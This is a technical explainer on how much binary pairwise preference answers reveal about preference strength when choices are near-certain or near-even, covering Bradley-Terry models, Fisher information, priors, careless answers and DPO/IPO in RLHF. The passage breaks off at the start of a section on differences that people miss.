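# Information loss in binary preference feedback when choices are near-certain or near-even

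## The sigmoid choice model and the information in one answer

Preference learning estimates how much people value things from the choices they make. Researchers usually ask people which of two options they prefer. Psychologists used such questions in the 1920s to measure the quality of handwriting and the strength of opinions. Economists apply much the same mathematics to decisions about cars, colleges and commuting. In machine learning, the method underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage for language models. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly.

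A two-way answer records the direction of a preference but not its strength. A person who drinks tea on seven mornings in ten and coffee on the other three will most likely answer "tea" if asked on a single morning, and so will a person who cannot stand coffee.

Pairs of chatbot responses work the same way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL named Jacob Zuma, a former president. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The user preferred GPT-4's response. Most people probably would, by a wide margin, but the data don't record the margin. If both responses had named Ramaphosa and differed only in a comma, the entry would still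 show one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

### From utilities to choice probabilities

A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. Machine-learning papers call it a reward function, or a reward model when a neural network computes it. The gap of a pair is the first option's utility minus the second's. The choice probability is the chance that the person picks the first option if asked. The usual link between the two is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. With g for the gap and p for the choice probability,

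p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

A gap of zero gives p = 0.5. Swapping the two options flips the sign of the gap and turns p into 1 − p. The curve flattens toward 0 and 1 without reaching either, so even at a gap of 6 the person would pick the worse option about once in 400 choices. Solving for the gap gives g = log(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, so the gap is measured in log-odds. The tea drinker's odds are 7 to 3, so the gap is 0.85.

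The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score and assumes that the probability of choosing one option over another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. These differences must add up. If tea scores 1 higher than coffee and coffee scores 1 higher than juice, then tea must score 2 higher than juice, and the person must pick tea over juice 88% of the time. The model therefore excludes circular preferences. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared options.

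Real votes come close to meeting this condition. Xing checked it on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the responses of two language models, using 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and the best-fitting scores lose only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Xing also notes that the votes pool many prompts and voters, and pooling can create loops by itself. The Bradley–Terry model is not exactly correct for data like these, but it is a usable approximation.

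In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the observer picks the specimen whose impression is higher at that moment. He spaced the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the sigmoid version in the same decade, for tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). The sigmoid follows if the fluctuations have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one.

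Stanford's *Glossary*, which accompanies a textbook on preference learning, describes the two versions as practically similar for most applications. They are similar in the middle of the curve but differ in the tails. If the strength of preference behind a 75% to 25% split counts as one unit, a 99.9% to 0.1% split implies a strength of 6.3 units under the sigmoid and 4.6 under the normal curve. The size of a very strong preference therefore depends partly on which curve the analyst assumed, and finding out which assumption was better would take a great many answers to questions on which people nearly all agree.

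### The unit of the gap

Utility gaps in this model are measured relative to the noise in a person's choices, so doubling both the utilities and the random fluctuations leaves every choice probability unchanged. In log-odds, the difference between two Gumbel fluctuations has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a gap of 4 means that the better option leads by a little over two standard deviations of noise. The gap does not measure how much the person would gain in absolute terms. Two people with the same gap of 4 may care about the choice to very different degrees if one of them chooses more erratically.

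Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. The standard deviation of judges' impressions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B lies one of A's standard deviations above A, and C lies one of B's standard deviations above B, so the second step is 1.5 times as large as the first. Judges should still prefer B to A just as often as they prefer C to B, in 71% of comparisons, because the noise grows in proportion to the step.

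The zero point is arbitrary as well. Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. So a reward model's score of 3.2 for a response is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

What counts as noise depends on who answers. The basic form of Thurstone's law describes one observer judging the same pair many times. Thurstone extended it to groups in which each person judges once, and thought this safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way". For language-model training, Halpern and colleagues define the choice probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. Under that definition, a 50–50 split could come from a thousand indifferent annotators or from two camps of five hundred who disagree strongly.

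Log-odds also depend on attention. In Xing's model they equal β × Δ, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first option shown. Δ is the difference that an evaluator would find after taking in everything relevant, and β is a multiplier for how much of it the evaluator notices. A pair can be "hard because close", with a small Δ, or "hard because hidden", with a large Δ and a β near zero. For example, annotators may split almost evenly between a correct response and a fluent one with a subtle error because few of them see the error, even if it matters a great deal. Only the product β × Δ can be inferred from choice probabilities, and more answers of the same kind will not separate the factors. The gap, in log-odds, is that product. It reflects what people chose under the conditions of the question, so it can be small even when the responses differ in a way that people would care about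 if they saw it.

### How a reward model learns from answers

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. In the standard recipe that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, they add a small final layer that turns the network's internal state into a single number, the score. For each comparison the model scores both responses. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the logistic loss,

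loss = −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response),

where σ is the sigmoid. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made, so reducing the total over a dataset amounts to finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Statisticians call the procedure maximum likelihood.

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.018 when it leads by 4. If the chosen response trails by 4, the loss is about 4.02. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an example changes the network, and its magnitude is one minus the probability the model gave to the observed choice. This magnitude is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.018 when the chosen response leads by 4, so once the model strongly favors the chosen response, each further confirmation barely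 changes the model.

Most preference datasets contain one answer per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning preference strength, uses MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each comparison. It kept one of the four at random for training "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed a measure of disagreement, but one of its source datasets had a single labeler for most comparisons, so it could use only the small subset with two or more.

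One answer per pair doesn't reveal the choice probability for any particular pair. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's, so a single answer always favours a larger gap. Only opposite choices on pairs with similar features limit that gap. Its size is therefore inferred from how often annotators made the opposite choice across similar pairs, and for some kinds of pairs those choices are scarce.

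### The information in one answer

If an analyst could ask one person to compare the same pair n times and get independent answers, or could find n pairs with the same gap, how precisely would the answers determine that gap?

Fisher information is the standard measure of the information in an answer. It is based on the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answer, treated as a function of the unknown gap. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* defines Fisher information as the expected curvature of that function (the second derivative with its sign reversed). A sharply curved log-likelihood has a narrow peak, so only a narrow range of gaps fits the data well. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of the gap can have a variance below one over the total information. Maximum-likelihood estimates approach this bound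 as answers accumulate, a result that *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies to reward models.

Let y be 1 if the person picks the first option, which has probability p under the sigmoid model, and 0 otherwise. Then y is a Bernoulli variable with mean p. It is 1 − p above the mean with probability p and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

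The slope of the sigmoid 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) is e^(−g) / (1 + e^(−g))², which is the same expression, p(1 − p).

Now take the log-likelihood of one answer, y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (y − p) / (p(1 − p)). Multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid converts this into a derivative with respect to the gap, the two factors of p(1 − p) cancel, and y − p remains. A second differentiation removes y and leaves −p(1 − p). One answer thus carries information p(1 − p) about the gap, n independent answers carry n times as much, and

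variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

Answers fix the gap most precisely at p = 0.5, even though their variance is greatest there. The analyst estimates the gap from the observed share of choices, and the sigmoid is steepest at p = 0.5, so a given error in the share produces the smallest error in the gap there. With 100 answers to an even pair, the share has a standard error of 0.05. The slope of the curve is 0.25, so the gap has a standard error of 0.2. At a gap of 4, the standard error of the share falls to 0.013, but the slope falls to 0.018, so the standard error of the gap rises to 0.75. In general, the information is the squared slope divided by the variance. The slope and the variance shrink by the same factor away from the middle, and because the slope is squared, the information shrinks by that factor too.

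In 1927, Thurstone warned that observed proportions of .99 and .55 are not equally reliable as evidence about separation. With equal numbers of judgments behind each, the .55 should get about nine times the weight of the .99 under the normal curve, and 25 times under the sigmoid. The same formula applies when examiners choose test questions, since a question that nearly every candidate gets right gives little information about any candidate's ability.

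The next table shows the information at several gaps and the number of answers needed to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.25, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.5. The number of answers needed is 16 divided by the information.

| Gap | Choice probability | Information in one answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 81 |
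| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 152 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 354 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 906 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 6,490 |

The number of answers needed rises slowly at first as the gap widens. A pair that people decide 73% to 27% needs only about a quarter more answers than an even one. Beyond a gap of 3 or so, each further unit multiplies the number needed by a factor approaching e, about 2.7. These figures use a large-sample approximation, which is poor when few answers go against the majority and breaks down when all the answers agree, because a share of 100% corresponds to an infinite gap.

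The answers also measure the gap in units of noise. Xing's formula for the information an answer carries about the underlying difference, Δ, is β²p(1 − p), which is at most β²/4. An even split caused by inattention, which means a low β, therefore carries very little information about Δ. At β = 0 the answers are completely random and carry none.

Less obviously, some noise helps with large differences. Let Δ be 4. At β = 1 the gap is 4, and one answer carries 0.018 units of information about Δ. At β = 0.5 the gap is 2, and the figure rises to 0.026, although the person is twice as noisy. The analyst has to know β to benefit from this, which is a serious condition. Evidence about the size of a difference comes from the person's inconsistency. A perfectly consistent person would always pick the better option, however small the difference, so their answers would reveal the order of the options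 but not the distances between them.

### Losing the size and losing the sign

Pairs with a choice probability close to 0 or 1 are in the saturated region, and pairs with a probability close to 0.5 are in the near-indifferent region. The table shows how precisely an answer estimates the gap in absolute terms, and by that measure saturated pairs are bad questions and near-indifferent pairs are good ones. Someone who only wants to know which option is better would rate the questions differently.

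Suppose an analyst knows that a gap is either +4 or −4. One answer favours one sign over the other at odds of 55 to 1. If the analyst instead knows that the gap is either 4 or 6, the person will almost certainly pick the first option in both cases, and that answer favours 6 over 4 at odds of only 1.02 to 1. If the gap is either +0.1 or −0.1, one answer favours one sign over the other at odds of only 1.1 to 1.

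The contrast between saturated and near-indifferent pairs becomes clearer with more answers. If 64 answers to a saturated pair split 63 to 1, the estimated gap is 4.1 with a standard error of about 1, so the 95% range runs from roughly 2.2 to 6.1. There is no real doubt about which option is better, but the odds in its favour could be 9 to 1 or 450 to 1. If 64 answers to a near-indifferent pair split 34 to 30, the estimated gap is 0.13 and the 95% range runs from about −0.4 to 0.6. The analyst can rule out a gap as large as 1 in either direction but cannot tell which option is better.

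How much either loss matters depends on how the scores are used. A developer who only wants the better of two responses can ignore the size of the gap between their scores, and does little harm by ranking a near-even pair the wrong way round. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. Under the standard training objective, as described by Halpern and colleagues, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(tilt strength × score), where the tilt strength sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. At a tilt strength of 1, estimating a gap as 6 instead of 4 makes the better response 7.4 times too likely relative to the worse one. At a tilt strength of 10, estimating a gap as −0.1 instead of +0.1 distorts the ratio by the same factor, in favour of the worse response.

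## Estimating a strong preference

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes an online shop that recommends products one at a time and records whether the visitor buys or skips. Online shops collect huge numbers of these choices, but most visitors skip most products. The probability of skipping is therefore close to 1 for nearly the whole catalogue, and the choices reveal little about how much anyone likes or dislikes a particular item.

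Suppose visitors prefer skipping to buying by a gap of 5 for a kettle and 7 for a foot spa. If each product is offered to 1,000 visitors, about seven will buy the kettle and about one will buy the foot spa. The kettle sells about seven times as often, which matters to the shop, but the evidence for that is about eight purchases in 2,000 answers.

### Why the cost grows exponentially

When the gap g is large, p is close to 1 and 1 − p is close to e^(−g), so the information in one answer, p(1 − p), is close to e^(−g) too. To reach a standard error of s, an analyst therefore needs about

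n ≈ e^g / s²

answers. Every 2.3 units of gap multiply the cost by ten.

Counting reversals, the times someone picks the less popular option, gives the same result. At a gap of g, n answers include about n × e^(−g) reversals, so the standard error is roughly one over the square root of that number. A standard error of 0.25 requires about 16 reversals whatever the gap, and at a gap of 10, collecting that many takes about 350,000 answers.

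Wang (2020) proves a general version of this in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*. When one of two outcomes is rare, the precision of the estimates grows with the number of rare outcomes, not the size of the dataset. Wang also shows that an analyst can discard most of the common outcomes without losing precision, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumber the rare ones and the analysis corrects for the discarding. The shop could therefore delete most of its skips. Duplicating the purchases to balance the data adds no information and can make the estimates worse.

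The number of comparisons needed can also grow exponentially in online RLHF, in which annotators judge responses that the language model produces as it learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute this to the sigmoid being flat at large gaps. They consider near-certain preferences common in practice, for instance when a question has one correct answer. Their algorithm avoids the exponential growth by periodically replacing the model that supplies the comparison response with an improved one, so that new responses aren't always compared with weak ones. This reduces the number of comparisons needed to find good responses, but not the number needed to measure a wide gap by repeatedly comparing the same pair.

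### When every answer agrees

Suppose that 100 people compare two responses and all pick the first. If each person picks it with probability p, the probability of that result is p^100. This keeps rising as the gap between the responses grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite.

A 95% bound is more useful. Solving p^100 = 0.05 gives p = 0.970, so the analyst can rule out a reversal rate above about 3%, which means the gap exceeds about 3.5. The answers set no upper limit. All 100 would agree 78% of the time if the true gap were 6 and 99.5% of the time if it were 10, so unanimity is only 1.3 times as likely with the larger gap. The lower bound rises slowly, roughly as log(n/3) for n unanimous answers, so a thousand would show only that the gap exceeds 5.8.

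Statistical software can report a finite estimate when the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) fits a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of their strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs is minus infinity. A standard statistics program printed −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. Anyone who took those numbers at face value would find no significant difference between the 76ers and the Spurs, who had won 13 games.

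To get a finite estimate, the analyst has to add something to the answers. Statisticians add a prior, a distribution that describes which gaps are plausible before anyone has answered. Machine-learning developers usually add regularization, a penalty on large scores or parameters, which has much the same effect. Kosmidis and Firth prove that one such penalty, derived from the Jeffreys prior, always gives finite estimates. For a single pair, it amounts to adding half an answer to each side, so a count of 100 to 0 becomes 100.5 to 0.5.

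In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) recommend a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with very long tails. They set its scale to 2.5 for most effects and 10 for a model's constant term. They chose 2.5 because, in their experience, changes of more than 5 in log-odds are unusual. The table shows the most probable gap under several priors, after a unanimous result and after a fairly close one.

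| Prior on the gap | 100 answers to 0 | 60 answers to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 0.41 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.4 | 0.39 |
| Half an answer on each side | 5.3 | 0.40 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.40 |
| Cauchy, scale 10 | 7.0 | 0.41 |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of two for the unanimous pair but hardly matters for the close pair. A default prior from applied regression may also be a poor fit for preference data, since the gap between a correct answer and gibberish could easily be larger than 5.

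Tuning regularization on held-out choices is a sensible way to prevent overfitting, but those choices are a weak guide to large gaps. Gaps of 5 and 7 predict the same choice, with probabilities of 99.3% and 99.9%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tuned regularization this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they used people's comparisons of short video clips to train software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They adjusted the penalty on their reward model until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

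When a pair has few answers, they can all agree even if the preference is weak. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 1 is better than option 3 by a gap of 1, so there is a 27% chance that the single answer favours option 3. If it does, maximum likelihood places option 3 infinitely far above option 1. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues gradually replace the recorded choices with the model's own predicted probabilities during training. The model still learns the right gap for pairs with many answers, but a single answer has little effect.

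### Careless answers

Some answers have nothing to do with the options, because an annotator misread the question or pressed the wrong key. If 2% of answers are coin flips, the choice probability becomes

0.98 × σ(g) + 0.01,

which can't exceed 0.99. A true gap of 6 then produces a choice probability of 0.988 instead of 0.9975, and an analyst who applies the ordinary sigmoid reads it as a gap of 4.4. A true gap of 10 reads as 4.6, and no gap can read as more than that.

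An analyst who knows the error rate can correct the bias, but much of the information is lost. At a gap of 6, a thousand answers contain about ten careless reversals and two or three genuine ones, with no way to tell them apart. The information in one answer falls about fivefold, from 0.0025 to 0.00048, so a standard error of 0.25 requires about 34,000 answers instead of 6,500.

For wider gaps, the number of answers needed grows as e^(2g), because genuine reversals become rarer while careless ones do not. At a gap of 8, carelessness raises that number from 48,000 to 1.5 million. On an even pair, the same carelessness removes only 4% of the information.

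Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, reasoning that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference between the clips. Such an assumption also keeps one stray click from distorting the scores much. If the model's scores for two options differ by 10 and an annotator picks the lower-scored one, the ordinary loss is 10, but assuming that 2% of answers are coin flips limits it to 4.6.

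The right allowance for random answers is hard to determine. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain their figure of 10%, and estimates the share of random answers from the data instead. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) cites human error rates of 12% to 37% from an earlier experiment, but those rates include honest mistakes on close pairs, so they overstate how often people answer carelessly.

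Answers about a single pair can't determine the size of the preference gap, because careless answers also produce reversals. If 1.2% of answers are reversals, the gap could be 4.4 with no carelessness, 6 if 2% of answers are careless, or arbitrarily large if 2.5% are. The analyst has to estimate the careless share from other questions, such as checks with an obvious answer.

### Large gaps during training

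The logistic loss gives little weight to pairs that a reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so training concentrates on pairs that the model scores similarly or ranks incorrectly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as "implicit hard-example mining". This helps the model get the order right, but it also makes training slow to correct the size of a large score gap.

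Averaged over many answers, the gradient on a gap is the true choice probability minus the model's. If the true gap is 2 and the model estimates 0, the difference is 0.38. If the true gap is 6 and the model estimates 4, the difference is 0.016. The estimate is off by 2 in both cases, but the correction is about 25 times smaller in the second.

If annotators always agree, the gradient shrinks toward zero without reaching it, so the fitted gap keeps growing. If each training step moves the gap in proportion to the gradient, going from 4 to 6 takes about six times as many steps as going from 0 to 4. The final value depends on the step size and on when the developer stops training, neither of which is related to how strongly people felt.

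Some methods subtract a margin from the score difference before computing the loss. *APLOT* (2025) shows that the gradient then stays strong until the difference exceeds the margin and fades beyond it. This method can produce larger score differences, but the binary answers don't determine how large the margin should be.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still uses the logistic loss. A response's score is τ × log(new probability / old probability), where the old probability comes from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. The setting τ is the inverse of the tilt strength, so a larger τ should keep the trained model closer to the reference.

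*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO's parameter τ, which is meant to prevent drastic changes to the model, fails to do so when a preference is certain. If everyone prefers one response, the best-fitting score difference is infinite, and dividing it by τ leaves it infinite. DPO's optimum therefore gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however large τ is.

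The preference only has to look certain in the data. If each annotator has a 0.8 probability of choosing one response over the other, three annotators will all choose it about half the time. With one annotator per pair, every pair looks certain. Azar and colleagues add that when there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will be compared only once and lose.

One example of the problem has three options, with each pair compared once and the answers forming a consistent ranking. DPO converged on the top option for every value of τ tested, regardless of the reference policy.

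Ordinary RLHF may avoid the worst of this because its reward models don't fit the data perfectly. Regularization keeps the scores finite, so the reference model still has some influence. The gap between scores may be arbitrary, but it is safer than an infinite one.

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which rewards the language model for a high choice probability instead of high log-odds. A choice probability can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses and everyone prefers the first, IPO gives the first response a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1, whereas DPO gives it 100% at both.

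*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) still presents IPO as a way to reduce overfitting in methods that rely on the Bradley–Terry model. But IPO doesn't recover the size of a strong preference. In the two-response example, true gaps of 4 and 6 change the language model by amounts that differ by only 3%. Azar and colleagues also used no more than four options in their experiments and left tests on language models to later work.

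### Errors that spread to other pairs

A model that assigns scores has to make the gaps between them add up, so an error in the size of one gap can give another gap the wrong sign. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example with three options, A, B and C. In the data, people prefer A to B 99% of the time and B to C 2% of the time. The first gap is +4.6 and the second is −3.9, so A should lead C by 0.7 and be preferred to it 67% of the time.

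Now suppose that two training runs learn slightly different probabilities that people prefer A to B, 99.99% in the first and 98.01% in the second. Each is within one percentage point of the data, so a test on A and B would hardly distinguish the two models. But the first model predicts that people will prefer A to C 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%), while the second predicts an even split.

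The sensitivity follows from the slope of the sigmoid. If p is the probability for the strong preference and q is the prediction for the unseen pair, a small change in p changes q by q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) times as much. In the example, this factor is 22. It is large only when the two strong preferences nearly cancel, which makes the prediction close to even. If people strongly preferred A to B and B to C, the model would predict a strong preference for A over C regardless of small changes in p. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the problem arises for any smooth S-shaped curve with the usual symmetry, so using Thurstone's normal curve would not remove it.

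In a test on language models, researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of examples. The second animal's share of wins against the third varied across training sets from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences on that missing pair sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the data.

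This supports the theory only loosely. Some jumps occurred where the formula does not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute these to the model's existing biases and to optimization difficulties. The formula predicts sensitivity only at the lowest settings of the varied share, so the experiment had few chances to test that prediction closely.

According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers must choose between modelling near-certain preferences faithfully and keeping predictions on other pairs stable. They suggest that faithful modelling may be better for a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and stability for a general-purpose one. Asking people to rank three or more options also makes predictions more stable, but such data cost more to collect.

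### When the size matters

The preference order is enough to pick the best of several responses. It is also enough in tasks with no randomness, since *ResponseRank* points out that the best policy in those tasks depends only on how the outcomes rank.

Even in reinforcement learning, misestimating the size of a strong preference can be harmless. If two responses start out equally likely and the tilt strength is 1, a reward gap of 4 leaves the worse response with a probability of 1.8%, and a gap of 6 leaves it with 0.25%. The difference hardly matters if the worse response is just clumsily worded, but it could matter if that response gives dangerous medical advice.

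The size of a preference is essential when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a cautious action always gives a mediocre result, while a risky one gives a good result 80% of the time and a terrible one otherwise. If the good result is better than the mediocre one by 1 in log-odds, the risky action is worth taking on average when the terrible result is worse than the mediocre one by less than 4. This assumes that log-odds measure what is at stake. A hundred unanimous answers show only that the terrible result is worse by more than 3.5, so we still can't tell whether the risk is worth taking. If the chance of failure were 25%, the threshold would be 3, and the same answers would be enough to reject the risk.

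The same difficulty arises when a developer must choose between improvements. Suppose there is time either to improve the formatting of every response, for a gain of 0.1 each, or to fix a serious error that affects 2% of responses. The fix is the better choice if it improves those responses by more than 5. A thousand unanimous answers would establish this, since they would imply a gap above 5.8 between the fixed and original responses. But if 2% of answers are random, about ten in a thousand will favor the original response. The ordinary sigmoid would then give an estimated gap of 4.6 or less, however serious the error, and the developer would choose the formatting.

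## Settling a near-even preference

Suppose a developer is choosing between two opening lines for a chatbot's replies. People prefer the first by a gap of 0.1, so 52.5% would pick it. By Fisher information, this is nearly the best possible pair to ask about, because one answer carries 0.249 units of information about the gap, out of a maximum of 0.25. But if the developer asks 101 people and follows the majority, they have a 31% chance of choosing the worse line.

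### Why the most informative answers are mostly noise

Fisher information measures the absolute precision of the estimated gap. Near 50–50, the standard error of the gap is about 2/√n, or 0.2 for 100 answers. That is small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.1 from a gap of 1, but not to reliably distinguish 0.1 from −0.1, because the standard error is twice the size of the gap.

For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, the gap has to be about 1.645 standard errors. Setting g = 1.645 × 2/√n gives

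n ≈ 10.8 / g².

Halving a small gap therefore quadruples the number of answers needed.

| Gap | Choice probability | Bits about the sign in one answer | Answers for a majority vote that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.0005 | 4,330 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0018 | 1,080 |
| 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.0072 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.044 | 42 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.87 | 1 |

The third column is for an analyst who knows the size of the gap but not its direction, and so starts with one bit of uncertainty. A single answer removes most of that uncertainty when the gap is 4, but only about a five-hundredth of it when the gap is 0.1.

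An answer with high entropy is hard to predict, but it may still reveal little about the person's preferences. A coin flip has a full bit of entropy and carries no information about anyone's preferences. An answer at a gap of 0.1 has an entropy of 0.998 bits, almost the maximum for a two-way question, and nearly all of this is noise in the person's choice.

The analyst can collect fewer answers by stopping early. If the gap is either +0.1 or −0.1, each answer changes the odds on the sign by a factor of 1.105, so a lead of 30 votes gives odds of 20 to 1 that the leading option is the preferred one. Stopping as soon as either option leads by 30 takes about 540 answers on average, half as many as the fixed vote. But the right lead depends on the size of the gap, which the analyst rarely knows. If the gap is 0.05, an analyst who stops at a lead of 30 will pick the wrong option 18% of the time.

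Not knowing the gap in advance increases the number of comparisons needed by only a small factor. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) proves that the number of comparisons needed to sort items into ranked groups grows at least as fast as 1/x², where x is the difference between two items' scores. Its algorithm works without being given these differences and comes within a factor of roughly log(2 log(2/x)) of that limit. This factor is 1.8 when x is 0.1 and only 2.7 when x is 0.001.

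### Close contests in practice

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a stricter standard than a correct majority. It requires a 90% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, which takes about 2.63/d² answers, where d is the distance of the choice probability from 0.5. At a gap of 0.1 (d ≈ 0.025), this is about 4,200 answers, four times as many as a majority vote requires.

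Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Most were easy to separate, and 26 votes would be enough at the median margin. But six pairs had win rates within ten points of even, and the formula requires 506 votes at their median margin. Close contests were more common on BigCodeArena, where people judge code after running it. There, 41% of comparisons were within ten points of even.

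Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate how many votes a comparison needs. In one example, a pilot of 50 votes splits 56% to 44%, which implies a requirement of 731 votes. This estimate is very uncertain because the pilot has a margin of error of 14 points. The true requirement could be below 70 votes, or the models could be exactly equal, in which case no number of votes would separate them.

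Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equally good. Establishing near-equality takes many answers too. Even if a pair is exactly even, it takes about 1,540 answers to narrow the 95% range for its gap to ±0.1.

Reward models learn from many pairs at once, but they are still most likely to misorder pairs with small gaps. A model can reverse a pair only if its error on the gap is at least as large as the gap itself. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses this fact to bound how many pairs a model can reverse. The share of pairs with an error of k or more can't exceed the average squared error divided by k². If the root-mean-square error is 0.2, at most 4% of pairs can be off by 1 or more, and at most 16% by 0.5 or more. For errors of 0.2 or more, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit reversals among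 pairs with gaps that small.

### A minimum for any method

A cleverer analysis can't avoid the 1/g² growth. Xing proves this by measuring how quickly evidence about the sign accumulates.

Suppose the gap is either +g or −g, and the truth is +g. With probability p, the person picks the better option, which moves the log of the odds on the sign by g in the right direction. With probability 1 − p, the answer moves it by g in the wrong direction. The average movement per answer is

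g × (2p − 1) = g × tanh(g/2).

The average shift in log-odds toward the correct preference per answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer distributions under +g and −g, which is roughly g²/2 for small gaps. One factor of g appears because each answer is weak evidence, and the other because answers are right only slightly more often than wrong. At a gap of 0.1, each answer shifts the log-odds by 0.1 in one direction or the other, but the average shift toward the correct preference is only 0.005.

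The divergence adds up across independent answers, so n answers provide n times as much. Xing then converts the total into an error rate using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The best possible test makes errors at a rate of (1 − distance)/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the total divergence. To keep the error rate at or below α, an analyst therefore needs

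n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (g × tanh(g/2)).

For a 5% error rate, the lower bound is 325 answers at a gap g of 0.1, 82 at 0.2 and 14 at 0.5. Majority voting needs about three times as many. It is the best test for this problem when the number of answers is fixed, so the difference arises because the bound is loose. The bound is still useful because it and the number of answers majority voting needs both grow as 1/g².

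Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't remove the limit either. Xing considers a learner that must identify the right reward function among M equally likely candidates. If each answer separates any two candidates by a divergence of at most d, then the error rate after n answers is at least 1 − (nd + log 2)/log M. With 1,000 candidates and a d of 0.005, an error rate of 5% requires at least 1,170 answers.

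### Differences that people miss

An even split can mean that the options are close in value, as assumed so far, or that they are far apart but few people notice the difference.

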